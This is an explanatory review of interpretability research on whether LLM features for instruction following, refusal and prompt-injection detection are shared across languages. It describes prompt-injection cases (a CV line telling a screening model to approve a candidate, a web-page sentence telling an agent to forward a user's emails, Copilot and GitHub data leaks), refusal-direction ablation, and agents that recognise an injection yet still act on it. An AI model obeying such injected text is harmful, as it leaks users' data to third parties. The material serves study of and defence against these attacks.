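# Are instruction-following and injection-detection features shared across languages inside large language models?

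## What it means for a feature to be shared across languages

Large language models learn mostly from English text, yet they follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in many other languages too. A model might convert every language into one common internal form and process it there. Or it might have learned separate mechanisms for English, Chinese and Yoruba, with the Yoruba one less reliable, that happen to give similar answers. The difference matters to researchers who study models' internals. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) point out in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* that a single analysis would cover every language if the representations are common, while separate mechanisms would need a separate analysis for each. The difference also matters for safety, because a protection that engineers develop and test in English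 might not protect people who write in other languages.

Suppose an English-speaking user asks an AI agent, a language model that can browse the web, read email and operate other software, to summarise a web page. The page contains a sentence in Chinese, written by someone with no authority over the agent, telling it to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. Does the sentence produce the same activity inside the model as its English translation would? Would a detector built from English attacks catch it? And would the agent then behave any differently?

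The planted sentence is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an instruction from someone not entitled to give it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call an injection direct when it appears in the user's prompt and indirect when it sits in an outside source such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The trick can work because nothing in the model's design separates instructions from other text. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

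Such attacks have worked on deployed products. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) describe two cases in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In one, an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data just by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. In the other, text planted in a public GitHub issue led an agent to expose the contents of its user's private repositories.

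Developers try to make up for the missing boundary with an instruction hierarchy. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which system instructions, normally from the developer who deploys the model, outrank the user's instructions, which outrank text returned by tools, including web pages. Priority depends only on the source, so in principle a Chinese sentence on a web page should carry as little weight as an English one.

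Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it only for attacks that mix untrusted text into a trusted prompt, and uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert a model's built-in safety filters. A user who rewords a request for bomb-making instructions until the model complies is jailbreaking it, because no third party has added text to the conversation.

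### Following, registering and refusing

These cases involve three abilities, which are following an instruction, detecting that an instruction comes from a source with no authority to give it, and refusing a harmful request. We can infer little about one of these abilities from evidence about another.

Refusing dangerous content is different from detecting injections. Users legitimately ask models to forward emails every day, so training a model to refuse dangerous content does little to make it reject "Forward these emails" when the instruction is injected. A user who asks how to make a bomb is entitled to give the model instructions, but the model should refuse because of the content. Not every instruction in an outside document is an injection, either. Kale and Vishwanath give the example of an email asking its reader to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop. It reads like a command,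 but it is addressed to a person and doesn't ask the agent to do anything.

A model "registers" an injection if its internal numbers differ, in a way a researcher can detect, when the text contains an instruction from a source not entitled to give one. This does not imply awareness, and a model can register an injection and still obey it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, therefore distinguish between an injection being present, the model recognising it internally, and the injection succeeding. They cite Dong and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B from 634 turns in which the agent had just read an injection and a detector on its internal state had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its written reasoning but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never discussed the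 risk. So even if a model registered injections in exactly the same way in English and Chinese, it might not resist them equally well in both.

### Activations, directions and detectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running list at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the token's original numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. Some parts of a layer, the attention heads, copy information from one token's stream to another's. This lets a Chinese sentence in the middle of a page affect the stream at the last token before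 the agent replies, where many detectors take their reading.

The stream may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers treat this list of numbers, called an activation, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in this space. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers project the activation onto the direction by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. Gupta and Tembey review earlier studies that found directions for truthfulness, harmfulness and refusal. The refusal direction, for example, is a model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones.

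A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. It computes a score z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and it flags an example when z passes a threshold. Most studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

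### Four senses of "shared"

When a paper reports that a feature is shared between languages, "shared" can mean any of four things. These range from weak to strong, but the order is rough because a study can find a strong causal effect without counting which features overlap.

Features **overlap** across two languages when the same ones are active as the model reads the same content in each. Researchers count these shared features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They also study what the languages have in common with a different method, the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from a middle layer to show which words they are closest to.

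A feature is shared in the sense of **readability** if a detector trained in one language works in another. Dong and colleagues trained a probe on English agent sessions and tested it on a Chinese replica, where it got an AUROC of 0.940, against 0.976 for a probe trained on Chinese. Something in the activations therefore carries over, but it may not be anything the model uses, or even the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath scored 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard injection-detection test without looking at the model, using only seven numbers that describe text lengths and position in the conversation. Translation would largely preserve cues of that kind.

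A feature is shared in its **causal effect** when an intervention found in one language changes behaviour in another. Researchers test this by adding a direction to the residual stream or removing it (ablation). In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted the refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while models read harmful requests in other languages. The models then answered far more of those requests. Removing a direction that only correlated with refusal would have changed little, so this direction must help cause refusal in those languages.

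A feature is **interchangeable** across languages if its value in one language can replace its value in another without disturbing the output. Activation patching tests this by replacing part of a model's activations on one input with those from another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) patched activations from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different concept, one layer at a time, and measured which concept the model output and in which language. A strict test of interchangeability should instead use two inputs with the same content, so that any disturbance comes from the change of language.

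Bogdanov and Huang showed that features can overlap across languages without being interchangeable. They trained an autoencoder to give similar features to the same maths problem in six languages. In Gemma-3-4B, it made the languages look more alike, but swapping feature values between them disturbed the output more, per feature swapped, at all 16 layers tested.

Two other methods look only at the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests give it the same task or conflict in several languages and compare its responses. Fine-tuning experiments train it further on examples in one language, then check whether its behaviour has changed in others. Both bear directly on what users will experience, but separate mechanisms for each language could produce the same results as a shared feature.

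### An example with two numbers

In a simplified example, a model's activations hold only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing, and the second indicates which language it is reading. The model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2, which is halfway between its values for harmless and harmful requests in English. The last row shows a low-resource language, meaning one with little training data or few language-processing tools.

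| Language | Harmless request | Harmful request | Difference | Harmful request refused? | AUROC within the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | yes | 1.0 |
| German | (0, 3) | (3.6, 3) | (3.6, 0) | yes | 1.0 |
| Low-resource | (0, 6) | (0.4, 6) | (0.4, 0) | no | 1.0 |

All three difference vectors point the same way, so comparing only their directions would show perfect agreement. AUROC is also perfect in each language, because the harmful request scores above the harmless one and AUROC doesn't depend on the size of the gap. But the harmful request in the low-resource language scores below the threshold that works in English and German, and the model answers it.

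The different senses of "shared" give different results here. The refusal feature overlaps across languages, since it is active on harmful requests in all three. It is also readable, since an English probe ranks requests correctly in all three languages, though a monitor that kept the English threshold would fail in the low-resource language. Ablating the refusal axis sets the first number to zero, and the model starts answering harmful requests in English and German. Ablation has no visible effect in the low-resource language, where the model was already complying. Adding more than 1.6 along the refusal axis makes the model refuse the harmful request in that language, but adding more than 2 makes it refuse the harmless one as well. The feature is interchangeable between English and German, since swapping their values of 4 and 3.6 doesn't change the model's behaviour. Swapping the English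 4 with the low-resource language's 0.4 makes the model answer the harmful request in English and refuse it in the low-resource language.

Something close to this happens in real models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also learned a direction from the high-resource languages, which they call a harmfulness direction but build the same way as a refusal direction. It still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on it, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse.

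Any kind of probe can rank examples well and still classify them poorly at a given threshold. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) transfers probes from English to nine other languages to predict whether a model will solve a problem, and notes that high AUROC is compatible with systematic over- or underconfidence. The standard injection probes that Kale and Vishwanath tested had a median AUROC of 0.87 at telling an attack from the same conversation without it, but at their default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of the conversations that contained no attack.

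The toy model oversimplifies in two ways. First, its harmful and harmless requests never mix, whereas Wang and colleagues found them less cleanly separated outside English and attribute many of the failures to this. Second, its difference vectors are exactly parallel. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that the Belarusian direction in the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was nearly parallel to the English one. But the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially from the English one, so even the first step of the example fails for those languages.

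Comparing such results takes some care because "low-resource" has no fixed meaning. Aziz and colleagues apply it to languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ivanova uses a scale from 0 to 5 that puts Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Belarusian, with about 5 million, in class 3. Aziz and colleagues treat Polish as high-resource, while Wang and colleagues list it among their mid- and low-resource languages. The label also isn't enough to predict how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned when a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, which depends on the model as well as the language. In Japanese, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.0% of harmful requests, while Gemma-2-9B answered 5.4%.

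## Reading middle layers as words: the logit lens and the question of an English pivot

The logit lens shows which word a model would output if it stopped partway through its layers. In a model translating French into Chinese, it showed English words in the middle layers, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about what that means. The model might translate everything into English and then into the output language, or it might work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closest to English words. Either explanation would be a reason to expect features to carry over from English to Chinese.

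### How the lens works

To produce its next token, a model takes the residual stream at the last position after the final layer and compares it with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities:

P(next token = t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h)

Here h is the activation (rescaled to a standard length), u_t is the stored vector for token t, and the sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. Every layer adds to the same stream, so an activation from layer 40 has as many numbers as one from layer 80. The logit lens simply applies the same formula to these earlier activations, which requires no extra training. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020.

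*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the lens to test whether Meta's Llama-2 models pass through English on the way to other languages. English made up 89.70% of the models' training data. Chinese made up only 0.13%, but that was still 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

A decoded token doesn't always reveal its language, since a token such as "an" is common in English, French and German. They therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word that could belong to only one language. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model copies a Chinese word after four examples of copying. In the cloze task, it fills in a missing word in a sentence, such as the word for something used to play soccer and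 basketball. For Chinese, they picked 139 single-token words whose English translations are also single tokens. They had 104 words for German, 56 for French and 115 for Russian, after dropping any that begin with the same token as the English word. At each layer, they then needed only the lens's probabilities for the correct word in the target language and for its English equivalent.

On translation and cloze, all three model sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) behaved alike. Through the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. English then rose sharply around the middle, and Chinese overtook it only near the end, with a jump over the last five layers. For translation into Chinese in the 70B model, which has 80 layers, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

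| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Token energy | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so the lens output from the first 40 layers is close to random guessing. Token energy measures how closely an activation aligns with the vocabulary's token vectors. A token energy of 20% means that the activation's typical cosine with these vectors is a fifth of their typical cosine with each other.

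### Translation, or concepts nearer to English?

Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Llama-2's middle layers hold an abstract concept when the model translates "fleur" into Chinese. Because the model was trained on so much English, this concept lies nearer to "flower" than to the Chinese word, so the lens ranks "flower" first. The more obvious interpretation is that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese. Their main evidence for an abstract concept is the low token energy. In layers 41 to 70, much of the activation points in directions that have little to do with any token, so the activation can't simply represent the English word. If they are right, English would still be a pivot in meaning, but the model would not be translating into English words.

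The softmax can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in probability. Suppose an activation scores 6 against "flower" and 4 against its Chinese translation, with every other token scoring far lower. The lens then gives "flower" a probability of 0.88 and the Chinese word 0.12, although the activation aligns well with both.

Later papers have cited this result for opposite conclusions. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites it as confirmation that Llama-2 reasons in an English-based space. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, cite it as evidence for a language-neutral space, but themselves argue for an English-centred one.

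Schut and colleagues studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the lens decoded each word's English equivalent in an intermediate layer. In Mandarin, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. The lens often decoded English equivalents for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it seldom did for prepositions and articles. The ranking suggests that models trained on more languages rely less on English, but that doesn't explain why Mixtral and Llama differ on French and German, which are high-resource languages for both.

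Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English-like space affects the output. To steer a model towards a topic, they took activations for that topic, subtracted those for a contrasting one (say, "love" minus "hate"), and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote in another language. A trial succeeded if the target word appeared in coherent text. Vectors built from English sentences worked better than those from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well. But the models know English best, so English sentences may just give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

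### Models trained on other mixes of languages

If the English words appear because the training data is mostly English, a model trained mainly on Chinese should produce Chinese words instead. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, as part of a broader proposal that a model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code or images. The lens can partly decode this shared space into words in the model's dominant language.

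In a test of 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs, translations had more similar internal representations than mismatched sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This held even for BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages.

The words the lens decoded depended on the mix of languages in the training data. For 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, Llama-3's activations between about layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, the middle-layer activations for English text were closer to Chinese. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

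BLOOM represents translations similarly even in layers where the logit lens produces no readable words in any language, so a shared representation doesn't need to resemble English.

Results for other models vary more. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found a mix of English and Japanese in the middle layers of two Japanese-focused models, Swallow and LLM-jp. The balance depended on which of the two languages was more similar to the output language. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found English in the middle layers of Mistral-7B but not in those of Qwen1.5.

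*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's internal language to test how far such findings depend on the method. For a given model and method, the results changed little with the subject of the text or the list of candidate languages. However, the way the estimated language changed from layer to layer could differ substantially between models.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of a model processing audio clips, with both clips and prompts in English. Of the top-ranked words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. A music clip produced the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. Simply translating the input into English would not explain the Chinese words.

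*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the lens probabilities for whole classes of tokens instead of looking for one word. With English as the source and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 through layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Patching experiments showed changes at mostly the same layers. The paper interprets these results as evidence that the model defaults to English and other high-resource Latin-script languages in its middle layers before shifting to the target language. Since English was also the source language in these examples, some of the English probability may come from the prompt.

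This seems to contradict Schut and colleagues, who found that function words seldom pass through English. But they looked for the English equivalent of the word the model went on to write, whereas *Language Defaults Before Content* counts any English function word. A model can favour English in general without translating the word it is about to write, and only translation would make English a pivot in the strict sense.

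### What a lens cannot show

A lens always outputs a ranking of tokens, even when the activation represents something that no token expresses. The result therefore depends on how the vocabulary splits each language into tokens. In the repetition task, Wendler and colleagues found that Chinese rose alongside English, while in other languages English came first. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian, 43% of the German and 55% of the French ones, so some of the detour through English may come from tokenization. Tokens can also be hard to assign to a language when scripts overlap. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports only English against non-English tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to tell apart.

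The tuned lens, a more accurate alternative to the logit lens, learns a correction for each layer so that its output matches the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because this training would convert an English intermediate into the Chinese answer, erasing the evidence of English they were looking for.

An activation's closeness to a word also doesn't show that the model uses that word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools, with little use for interventions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), presents the Jacobian lens, which serves both purposes. This method multiplies an activation by a matrix before comparing it with the vocabulary. The matrix estimates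 how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 text samples. If the matrix is replaced with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens on multilingual prompts. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. They then swapped the activation's components along "big" and "bigger" with those along "long" and "longer", and the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". A direction with an English label can thus help determine a Chinese answer. But the swap would work equally well if the direction stood for a concept whose nearest word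 happens to be English, so it doesn't settle whether the model pivots through English.

Another of their experiments shows that a word's appearance in the lens reveals little about whether the model uses it. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model answer "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared about equally often in every task, but the swap affected only some tasks.

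*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, published on the forum LessWrong, replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also gives preliminary evidence that Chinese characters for "what does this mean" play a causal role when the model processes ambiguous sentences, which suggests that causally important labels are not always English.

### Changing the concept without changing the language

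Activation patching offers a more direct test of whether concept and language are separate. *Separating Tongue from Thought* patches last-token activations from a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese one and averages the results over 200 pairs of prompts. Suppose the first prompt is about a book and the second about a lemon. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the model would still give "lemon" in Chinese after patching at any layer up to 11. Patching at layers 12 to 16 would produce "lemon" in Italian, and patching at later layers would produce "book" in Italian.

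The patches at layers 12 to 16 therefore changed the language but not the concept. In this task, the model determines the output language before the concept, but parallel work on factual recall found the reverse order.

This result fits two accounts. The model may represent concept and language separately, or it may store "book in German" as a single unit and use a different routine to translate it into each language. To decide between them, the researchers averaged the activations for the same concept across prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average at the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt.

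If each activation is a concept part c plus a language part l_i, the average is c plus the mean of the l_i, which preserves the concept. Averaging should garble the concept if the two parts are inseparable. The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the averaged activation than with one patched from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement seems to come from combining languages. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Llama-2-70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. When asked for a definition instead of a translation, Llama-2-7B could define an averaged concept about as well as one given in the prompt.

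Schut and colleagues found a similar result for facts. They blended activations from English and Dutch prompts that asked for facts such as the capital of Canada, varying the proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the English and Dutch levels, which suggests that blending the languages preserves the fact.

These experiments are strong evidence against storing each concept separately for each language, and they come close to showing that simple word concepts are interchangeable. But they don't rule out an English pivot, because a model that internally turned all five source words into the English "book" would also have five matching activations, and their average would work just as well. The evidence from BLOOM, Baichuan-2 and the audio model is more useful here, because the words that a lens finds vary with the model, and in BLOOM the activations for translations remain similar even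 when the lens finds no readable words. This fits a shared concept space with a bias towards the dominant language better than it fits routine translation into English.

### From words to instructions

Most of this evidence concerns single words or simple facts, and *Separating Tongue from Thought* acknowledges that more complex concepts might behave differently. An instruction such as "Forward these emails to this address" has no single token that sums it up. A lens can list the concepts in the instruction but can't show how the model relates them. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the readout includes "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not the relation between them.

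Likewise, if "forward" and "email" appeared in a model's middle layers as it read a sentence on a Chinese web page, that would suggest that the model had represented the sentence's topic. It would not show whether the model treats the sentence as an order, or from whom. Gurnee and colleagues found "injection" and "fake" in the Jacobian lens while Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, but that example doesn't compare the same injection across languages.

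Authority is even harder to study this way, because it depends on where the words come from. To test whether languages share a representation of authority, a patching experiment would have to keep the sentence fixed, change only its source, and insert the resulting difference in activations into a prompt in another language. The word-translation and factual-recall experiments never vary the source of an instruction, so they don't answer this question.

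## Sparse features and circuits: which features are shared, and which can be swapped

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break an activation into features that, unlike the output of a lens, needn't match any word in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can count the features active in both English and Chinese, remove them, or copy their values from one language to the other. The method also works for features involved in following instructions, but most multilingual studies have applied it to simpler material such as grammar, opposites and arithmetic.

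### Breaking an activation into features

Shared features are hard to identify from single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that is active in two languages might therefore be responding to something different in each.

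An SAE tries to separate these jobs. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f(x) is a much longer list with one number per feature. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zeros. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second equation rebuilds the activation by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training makes the rebuilt x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero. To keep them at zero, some SAEs penalize the total strength of the features, and others keep only the K strongest. One public SAE for Llama 3.2 1B keeps 32 out of about 131,000 features at each layer.

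An SAE learns its features without being given their meanings, so researchers label them afterwards by reading the texts on which they are most active. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and the error x − x̂ can contain something important. *Language Defaults Before Content* found that adding a single direction at layer 16 of Gemma-3-4B switched the output to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced this effect. Languages could therefore share a direction that an SAE misses.

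*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English weakly represent both connections between languages and features of rarer languages. Many of the public SAEs used in multilingual studies were trained mainly on English.

An SAE describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. A cross-layer transcoder does. It imitates the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, define it as follows, where h_ℓ is the input to the block at layer ℓ and m̂_ℓ' is the estimated output of the block at layer ℓ':

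z_ℓ = ReLU(W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b_enc^ℓ)

m̂_ℓ' = Σ_{ℓ ≤ ℓ'} W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ'} z_ℓ + b_dec^ℓ'

A feature that the transcoder reads at layer 5 can contribute directly to the output of layer 5 and every later layer, through a separate matrix for each. Researchers can trace these contributions to draw an attribution graph, which shows the features that led to a particular output and how they influenced one another. They usually keep only the strongest influences. The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model rather than the model itself, so researchers still need to test its predictions by changing the features in the real model.

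### Grammar features that serve many languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense, they trained a separate linear probe in each language and estimated which SAE features most affected the probe's predictions.

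Up to half of the 32 most influential features for a concept were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Features for different concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so the sharing is not due only to a few features that affect every probe. The two models had similar overlap, which suggests that shared grammar features don't require balanced training data.

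Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that ranked among the most influential in at least two languages. The Llama probes' accuracy fell to 61% on average, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the effect.

These ablations show what the probes depend on, but the researchers added the probes, which aren't part of the model. To test the model itself, the researchers set one feature at a time to an artificial value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the grammar of the translation, for instance from present to past tense, and usually left the other concepts unchanged, so a shared feature can have a causal effect in several languages. But for some concepts, changing one feature wasn't enough, and some features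 with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. The researchers also had to tune the values for each concept and language, often beyond their natural range. The experiment didn't test whether a feature's value from one language could replace its value in another.

Since Llama's training was mostly English, its shared features might exist only because English dominates. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% down to 20%. For each transcoder feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages:

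H(f) = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

Here p_l is language l's share of the text sequences on which the feature is active. After rescaling, the score runs from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature spread evenly over all five. A feature divided equally between two languages scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the mix of languages. A model trained on equal amounts of the four languages other than English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore do not require a dominant language, which agrees with the earlier evidence from BLOOM.

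Close to the output, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features for each language that were active on at least half of that language's tokens. When they set one language's features to zero and added another's, the right word in the second language moved up the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually took further changes.

Their models still did worse outside English. When they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the late layers. Arabic also had a problem at the input, because the tokenizer often split its words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble. So a feature can be shared in the middle of a model while the steps leading into or out of it work less well in some languages. These models had at most 178 million parameters. The pattern was missing from the four-layer models but also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B.

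### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three attribution graphs, one group of features represents the operation of finding an opposite, and another represents the size meaning of "small". Together they activate features for "large". A separate group tracks the prompt's language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and helps select the word for "large" in that language.

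The team tested each part by changing it in the real model. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the original prompt used. When they replaced the size features with heat features from an English prompt about "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

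Features found in English can therefore do the same job in French and Chinese, which comes closer to showing interchangeability than the grammar experiments do. But in all three languages, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their natural strength, and the main experiment used six times. A strict test of interchangeability would use the features at their natural strength.

In the same example, the measured overlap depends on whether researchers count all active features or only those that contribute substantially to the answer. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

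To see whether such sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. English still had an advantage at the output, where the shared "large" features tended to have stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages relied more on extra language-specific features. This may be why lenses show English words in the middle layers even when the features there are shared by every language.

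The detailed circuit is one of the successes the team chose to publish, and they report that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, although the "opposite" features seem to work partly by changing where the model attends.

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a different kind of circuit study, shows why similar procedures needn't rely on shared components. It tested models on sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". BLOOM-560M used nearly the same attention heads for this task in English and Chinese. How often each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English.

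An English-only model and a Chinese-only model learned largely the same procedure, although they shared neither parameters nor training data. A multilingual model that follows similar steps in two languages might likewise have learned them twice. To check, researchers have to identify the components that carry out the steps, as Zhang and colleagues did in BLOOM. They also found a partly shared circuit in Qwen2-0.5B. When the task was to produce a past-tense verb, the two languages used many of the same attention heads, but one head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English, which, unlike Chinese, has past-tense verb endings.

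### Features tied to one language or script

Deng and colleagues looked for the opposite of a shared feature. They scored each SAE feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in nine others, using two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In most languages one feature stood out at each layer, sometimes with a second close behind. They then removed a language's top two features from the residual stream. If d is a feature's direction scaled to length 1, the activation x becomes

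x' = x − d(d·x)

Removing features specific to one language made the models much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on other languages. At some layers, removing two French features together harmed French prediction more than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. But some features were not exclusive to one language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish.

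*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) applied a stricter definition of language-specific features to Llama 3.2 1B. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Suppressing a language's own features mainly harmed the model's performance in that language, but suppressing English features had little effect.

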